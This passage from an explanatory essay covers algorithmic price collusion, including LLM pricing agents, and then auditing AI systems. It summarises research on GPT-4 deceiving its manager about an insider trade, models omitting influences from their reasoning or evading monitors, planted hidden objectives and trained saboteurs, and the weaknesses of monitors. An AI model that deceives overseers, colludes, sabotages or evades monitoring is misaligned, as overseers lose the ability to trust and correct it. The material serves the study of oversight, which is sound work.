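| Both charge the price that a monopolist would, 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| The first cuts to 1.66, the second stays at 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

The two sellers' combined profit is highest when both charge 1.92, but each would earn 22% more in the next period by undercutting the other. High prices can therefore last only if something makes undercutting unattractive.

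Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the monopoly level. The average over 1,000 runs of the main experiment was 85%. It ranged from about 70% to 90% as the researchers varied how fast the algorithms learned and how much they experimented. With three sellers the average fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

### Testing for punishment with a forced price cut

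High prices alone don't show that the algorithms had learned to collude, since the algorithms may have failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. To distinguish the two possibilities, Calvano and colleagues waited for the algorithms to settle down, then stopped the learning. They forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period, then let both choose freely again.

The second seller cut its own price in the next period, which it would have had no particular reason to do if it had merely failed to learn. Both prices then climbed back to their old level, typically within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first earned less than if it had left its price alone. Nobody had programmed this pattern, which matches what economists call a reward-and-punishment strategy.

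An auditor could run a version of this test on a copy of one firm's algorithm by giving it a false history in which a rival has just cut its price. The auditor would look for a price cut in response that is deeper than short-term profit can explain, followed by a return to high prices. A price cut alone would not prove collusion, because competitive sellers also respond to cheaper rivals.

### Language models and traders

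Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents into a similar market. In each period, each agent received recent prices, sales and profits and its own earlier notes, then set a price. The main experiments used GPT-4, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two sets of instructions.

Both sets of instructions told the agent to maximize long-run profit. The first also told it not to do anything that undermines profitability, while the second reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but were clearly higher under the first. Neither set mentions collusion, so a compliance officer who read them would probably find nothing wrong. The agents wrote in their notes about avoiding price wars, and further tests suggested that this concern helped keep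 prices up.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies collusion in financial markets. Its simulated traders use Q-learning and have private information about an asset's value. A small example shows what they could gain by ordering fewer shares. Two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they order raise the price by $1.

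| Orders | Price rise | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each competes and orders 3,333 shares | $6.67 | $11,111 |
| Each holds back and orders 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 |
| One orders 3,750, the other 2,500 | $6.25 | $14,063 and $9,375 |

When both hold back, they earn more and the price reflects less of what they know. Other investors then trade at a price further from the real value.

Dou and colleagues found that their algorithms reached profits above the competitive level in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, an algorithm could detect from the price that a rival had ordered too much, and it punished the rival as in the pricing experiments. When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms couldn't detect this, but they still avoided large orders. They had learned to do so after a few unlucky losses, and then tried large orders too rarely to correct the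 mistake. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". A test for punishment would miss it, although it is just as expensive for everyone else.

### How realistic are the simulations?

The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 periods to settle in the main experiment. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years. Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation first, but then the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles the market and the firms' rivals. The language models needed only 300 periods, so slowness is a much weaker objection to the experiment that used them.

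Collusion may also depend on which rival an algorithm trained with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained algorithms against one rival and then matched them with another. The high prices generally did not last, which suggests that the algorithms had adapted to the specific rival they trained with. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that apparent collusion can come from too little experimentation. Most of these test markets also have a few identical sellers and customers who never change, while real firms use different software and can face new competitors.

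There is much less evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. That fits the simulations, but the researchers could not see the algorithms and had to infer which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

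### An audit based on regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that uses data the seller collects: the probability with which the algorithm chose each price, the price it charged, and how much it sold. The audit doesn't require the algorithm's code or a simulated market. It measures regret, the extra profit the seller could have made with other prices.

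Suppose a shop sells a product that costs it £4. On 90 days it charges £10 and sells 10 a day, for a daily profit of £60. On 10 other days, chosen at random, it charges £8 and sells 20 a day, for a daily profit of £80. Because those days were chosen at random, the shop could probably have earned about £20 more on each of the other 90 days by charging £8. This lost profit is called regret. A seller that was competing would have noticed that the lower price earned more. A seller that keeps its price high because a rival would punish a cut shows this kind of regret, as does the seller in the pricing simulation who could earn 22% more.

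The auditor also has to look at each price separately. Suppose another shop charges £6 on the half of days when a rival has a sale and £10 on the other half.

| | Price charged | Profit at £6 | Profit at £8 | Profit at £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a rival's sale | £6 | £48 | £20 | £6 |
| Other days | £10 | £50 | £80 | £60 |

The shop averages £54 a day, which is more than any single price would have earned, so a simple test finds no regret. But on the days when it charged £10, it would have made £20 more at £8. Calibrated regret makes this comparison for every price the seller used. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) uses an example to show that this stricter measure is needed to exclude more of the algorithms that promote collusion.

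A seller passes if its regret is small enough, given the amount of data. Passing is evidence that its prices were close to the most profitable response to the market it faced, so collusion isn't needed to explain them. Hartline and colleagues show that good algorithms can pass if they collect the right data, and that algorithms colluding on high prices cannot pass. A seller with no competitors can charge a monopoly price without any regret, so passing doesn't prove that prices are low. A badly designed algorithm can fail without colluding, because it misses profitable prices.

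The audit's main practical weakness is that profit depends on cost, which the regulator may not know. If the first shop's product really costs £7, then £10 earns £30 a day and £8 earns only £20, so the regret disappears. Any cost above £6 would have the same effect. Experiments in the refined version showed that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may be unable to detect prices above the competitive level. An auditor would therefore want invoices as well as prices.

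The original method also required the algorithm to give every price some chance of being chosen, which costs the seller money when it tries a bad one. The 2025 paper relaxes this requirement by testing a pessimistic estimate of regret. The seller still has to record the probability of choosing each price, and few firms have a reason to do so unless a regulator asks.

### RealPage and rents

The best-known legal case about pricing software is against RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents and leases, and that the software used the data to help them all charge more. Six large landlords became defendants in January 2025. The alleged wrong lies largely in what people agreed to share, so the case didn't require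 anyone to show that algorithms had learned to collude, and the evidence includes contracts, data feeds and e-mails as well as prices.

In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement, which needed a judge's approval. RealPage would pay no penalty and admit no wrongdoing. Its software could no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if they were at least 12 months old. The company would also have to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. In a separate class action by tenants in Tennessee, more than two dozen landlords had agreed by that autumn to pay over $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest landlord.

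The proposed terms mostly restrict the software's inputs, so a monitor can check the dates in a training set and the sources of a data feed without knowing why the model recommended a particular rent. Those checks wouldn't show whether rents had fallen to a competitive level, or whether the landlords' algorithms were keeping them high in some other way. To find out, the monitor would need the landlords' prices, vacancies and costs.

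## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

A language model can read 10,000 scheduling decisions a day, which no person can do. Under the usual proposal, an AI reviewer reads every decision and passes the doubtful ones to people. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 are faulty, and the reviewer flags 90 of those along with 5% of the sound decisions. People receive 90 + 495 = 585 cases. At five minutes each, these take about 49 hours to check, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000.

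The other ten faults never reach a person. The hospital could look for them by sampling the decisions that the reviewer let through, but only about one in 940 of those is faulty. About 85% of the flagged cases are false alarms, and people who see mostly false alarms may dismiss a valid one.

AI reviewers can do several quite different jobs:

| Job | Question it might answer about a theatre list |
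|---|---|
| Check stated rules | Does the list follow the hospital's written policy? |
| Judge written reasoning | Did the agent leave out the B patient for an improper reason? |
| Search for a hidden objective | Does the agent favour one surgeon's patients, whatever its instructions? |
| Argue opposing sides before a human judge | Should the list include the B patient? |

### Checking stated rules

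Many rules don't need an AI reviewer. A short program can add up theatre hours and bed-days exactly. An AI reviewer is more useful for rules written in ordinary language, such as "no nurse works more than five shifts in a row except in an emergency".

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of AI judge that grade work against written criteria: general language models and cheaper, faster "decision models". One decision model, Jev, comes with a warning that it may read negation and scope literally, which could matter for the words "no" and "except" in the nursing rule. Language models told to watch for both problems still made nearly all of the errors that Jev had made confidently.

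When people see only the cases that an AI reviewer finds doubtful, its confident errors do the most harm. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines a scheme that accepts an AI judge's confident verdicts and escalates the rest. It concludes that confident errors are a reason not to let any automated judge make consequential decisions alone.

### Is written reasoning evidence of why a system acted?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text might seem to give an auditor the log that a learned policy lacks.

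In an early experiment, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023, *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*) had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. It received a tip about a coming merger and was also told that management disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason. The report would have misled a reviewer, but it is encouraging that the reasoning GPT-4 had written beforehand mentioned the tip.

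Newer models' reasoning often omits things that appear to have influenced the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received evidence of which answer the user would prefer. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as e-mails. Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how it arrived. The researchers then measured how often an answer did so without any record of that decision in the reasoning:

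unrecorded share = F × (1 − R)

Here F is the share of all answers that follow the preference, and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the unrecorded share is 20% of all answers.

For all 15 models, the unrecorded share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool. A scheduling agent gets much of its information through tools, from waiting lists, staff records and e-mails. If the head of surgery's e-mails show that she prefers A operations, the agent might favour those operations without recording this in its reasoning.

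Gema and colleagues also had an AI monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers tailored to a preference. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Showing it the reasoning as well as the question and answer raised its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool.

Instructing the models didn't reliably help. When the researchers told them to attribute every relevant fact to its source, the gap between messages and tools narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning left out more of the preferences in users' messages.

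These measurements depend on an AI reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled which reasoning recorded the decision. A second model confirmed the main findings but gave somewhat different rates. The experiment didn't test whether the reasoning caused the answer.

An auditor should still read the reasoning, because an admission in it is a good lead, as the notes about price wars were in the pricing experiments with language models. Finding no admission is much weaker evidence that nothing improper happened.

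Some auditors won't be able to read a model's reasoning in full. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic can return the raw text. Google displays the full reasoning in its console but not to software that calls the model. A hospital would need to check how much of the reasoning it could see before it bought a scheduling agent.

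### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

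OpenAI tested Astra both with and without pressure to evade its monitors, according to documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The evidence that Astra can evade them comes largely from the tests that applied this pressure. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on the share of faults the monitor catches as well as how many the model commits. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's faults and only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean the same number of faults. An auditor would need the real percentages to interpret the drop.

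Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold before people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. One is that the model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so to solve complex problems. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

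### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor can read a conventional solver's objective in the written model, but a language-model agent might have acquired a goal in training that nobody wrote down. Researchers use auditing games to study whether auditors could find such a goal. In these games, one group trains a model to have a secret goal and another group investigates the model without knowing what the goal is.

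*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game Anthropic organised in which four teams looked for a model's secret goal. The goal was to exploit flaws in the software that scored the model's answers during training. Three teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

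People who know the answer can't repeat the test, so later tests used AI investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, trained them not to confess, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones.

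| Test | Reviewer | Reviewed system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI agent | Test models with 10 planted behaviours | Found 7 of 10 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, by conversation alone | Versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Right in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 with the best extra tool | Versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Right in 58.0% of runs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Found 1 of 3 saboteurs |
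| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent and a researcher | Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sorted all five models correctly |

The 58.0% success rate reflects a lenient standard, since one correct guess in ten counted as success. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the test couldn't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none. The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For the hardest group, it averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

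The investigator easily found behaviour that appeared in most conversations, such as flattery. Through conversation alone, it rarely discovered that a model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. A scheduling agent that favoured one surgeon's patients would be more like that model. A paired test that changed only the surgeon's name might expose the favouritism, but the auditor would have to think of varying that detail.

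Access to a model's internals helped the investigator less than a tool that generated many varied prompts. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports better results with internals. Its method ranked the planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, first in all six runs. But the researchers compared conversations that displayed the objective with ones that didn't, and a real auditor wouldn't know which conversations to choose.

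In Treutlein and colleagues' test, the agent produced about 2,100 transcripts across the five models. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but its averages and overall summary left out the evidence for two of the saboteurs. The researcher found that evidence within two hours by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Coin tosses would sort all five models correctly only about once in 32 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. A hospital with an AI reviewer could copy the researcher's method by having someone read the worst cases each week rather than relying on the average score alone.

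### Letting two systems argue

In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The idea is that people who can't assess a plan on their own may be able to choose between two arguments if each system exposes the other's mistakes. For the theatre list, one system might point to the two empty bed-days, and the other might give the contrastive explanation that including a B patient would lose a point.

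*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments. The judges were 507 people without expertise in those subjects, who each chose between two statements before and after a debate.

| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
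|---|---|---|
| One judge, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, after a single AI adviser argued for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group of judges with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic.

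AI judges gave mixed results. When the judges had no planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more favourable to AI judges. In its debates about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

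Review also tends to get harder as the reviewed system improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites 2024 research in which judges with a single AI adviser agreed with it more often and became less accurate when the adviser was stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in strength between the reviewer and the system, but all four succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

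Neither these debates nor the experiments by Gema, Sheshadri, Treutlein and their colleagues used schedules, routes or trades. The debates also had an answer key, so the judge's accuracy could be scored. Nobody could score it if two systems argued over whether a B operation is worth 4 points or 6. If they argued over whether operation A takes 6 hours or 7, checking theatre records would be easier than holding a debate.

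### When reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose two AI reviewers each approve 10% of faulty plans by mistake, and a plan goes ahead only if both approve it. Out of 1,000 faulty plans, the first reviewer approves 100. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, it approves about 10 of those, which then go ahead. If both reviewers always make the same mistakes, all 100 go ahead, as many as with one reviewer.

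Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors, then

share of faults that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. Two reviewers whose errors were that correlated would both approve about 45 of the 1,000 faulty plans.

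| Correlation between errors | Faulty plans that both approve, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 |

The same correlation determines how many independent judges the panel of nine is worth:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the test items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The answer key may be wrong on some of the 51, in which case the true correlation between the judges' errors is lower.

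Buying the second reviewer from a different company may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family.

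A different method of checking is likely to help more than another language model. Suppose an agent leaves out the bed limit because the hospital's request mentions beds only briefly. A second language model that reads the same request could easily overlook the limit too. A program that compares each day's list with the number of beds doesn't read the request, so it would catch the error. The hospital could also plant known faults in old theatre lists and count how many both reviewers miss.

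### Testing whether people understand the work

Software developers at AI companies already rely on AI reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have another copy of Astra read Astra's output. The errors of two copies of one model may be close to fully correlated.

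Bodkin and colleagues propose to audit the people instead. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of work, study it, and call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, where they explain the work for perhaps 90 minutes without help from AI. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer questions. They need a thorough understanding of the design, the implementation and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

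The same division would suit a hospital. Its planners should know where the 6 hours for operation A came from, who chose the points, and what happens if the solver finds no plan, but they shouldn't have to retrace the solver's search.

If the team fails an audit, the organisation must pause any release that depends on the work until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Most hospitals couldn't manage that many, so the auditors would have to choose cases that look risky instead of choosing at random.

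Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data on how people review code in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Regular contributors' median output grew by 183% over the same period. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code, comments per line would fall by roughly that much. Reviewers therefore seem not to have kept up with the growth in code, but they aren't necessarily trying less hard.

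Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Its designers had the leading AI developers in mind, though they think other organisations could adapt the idea. They accept that auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to fail it. They want short notice for the meeting because staff may cram for it. They also want the organisation, rather than individuals, to face the consequences of failure. Otherwise the audits could shift blame onto staff, as Green found that human oversight policies do.

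Passing the audit wouldn't prove that a plan was right, because a planner could explain exactly how the hospital estimated 6 hours for an operation that takes 7. The audit is better suited to finding parts of a system that nobody understands any more. At Knight Capital, for example, an auditor might have asked what the reused setting would do on a server that still had the old code.
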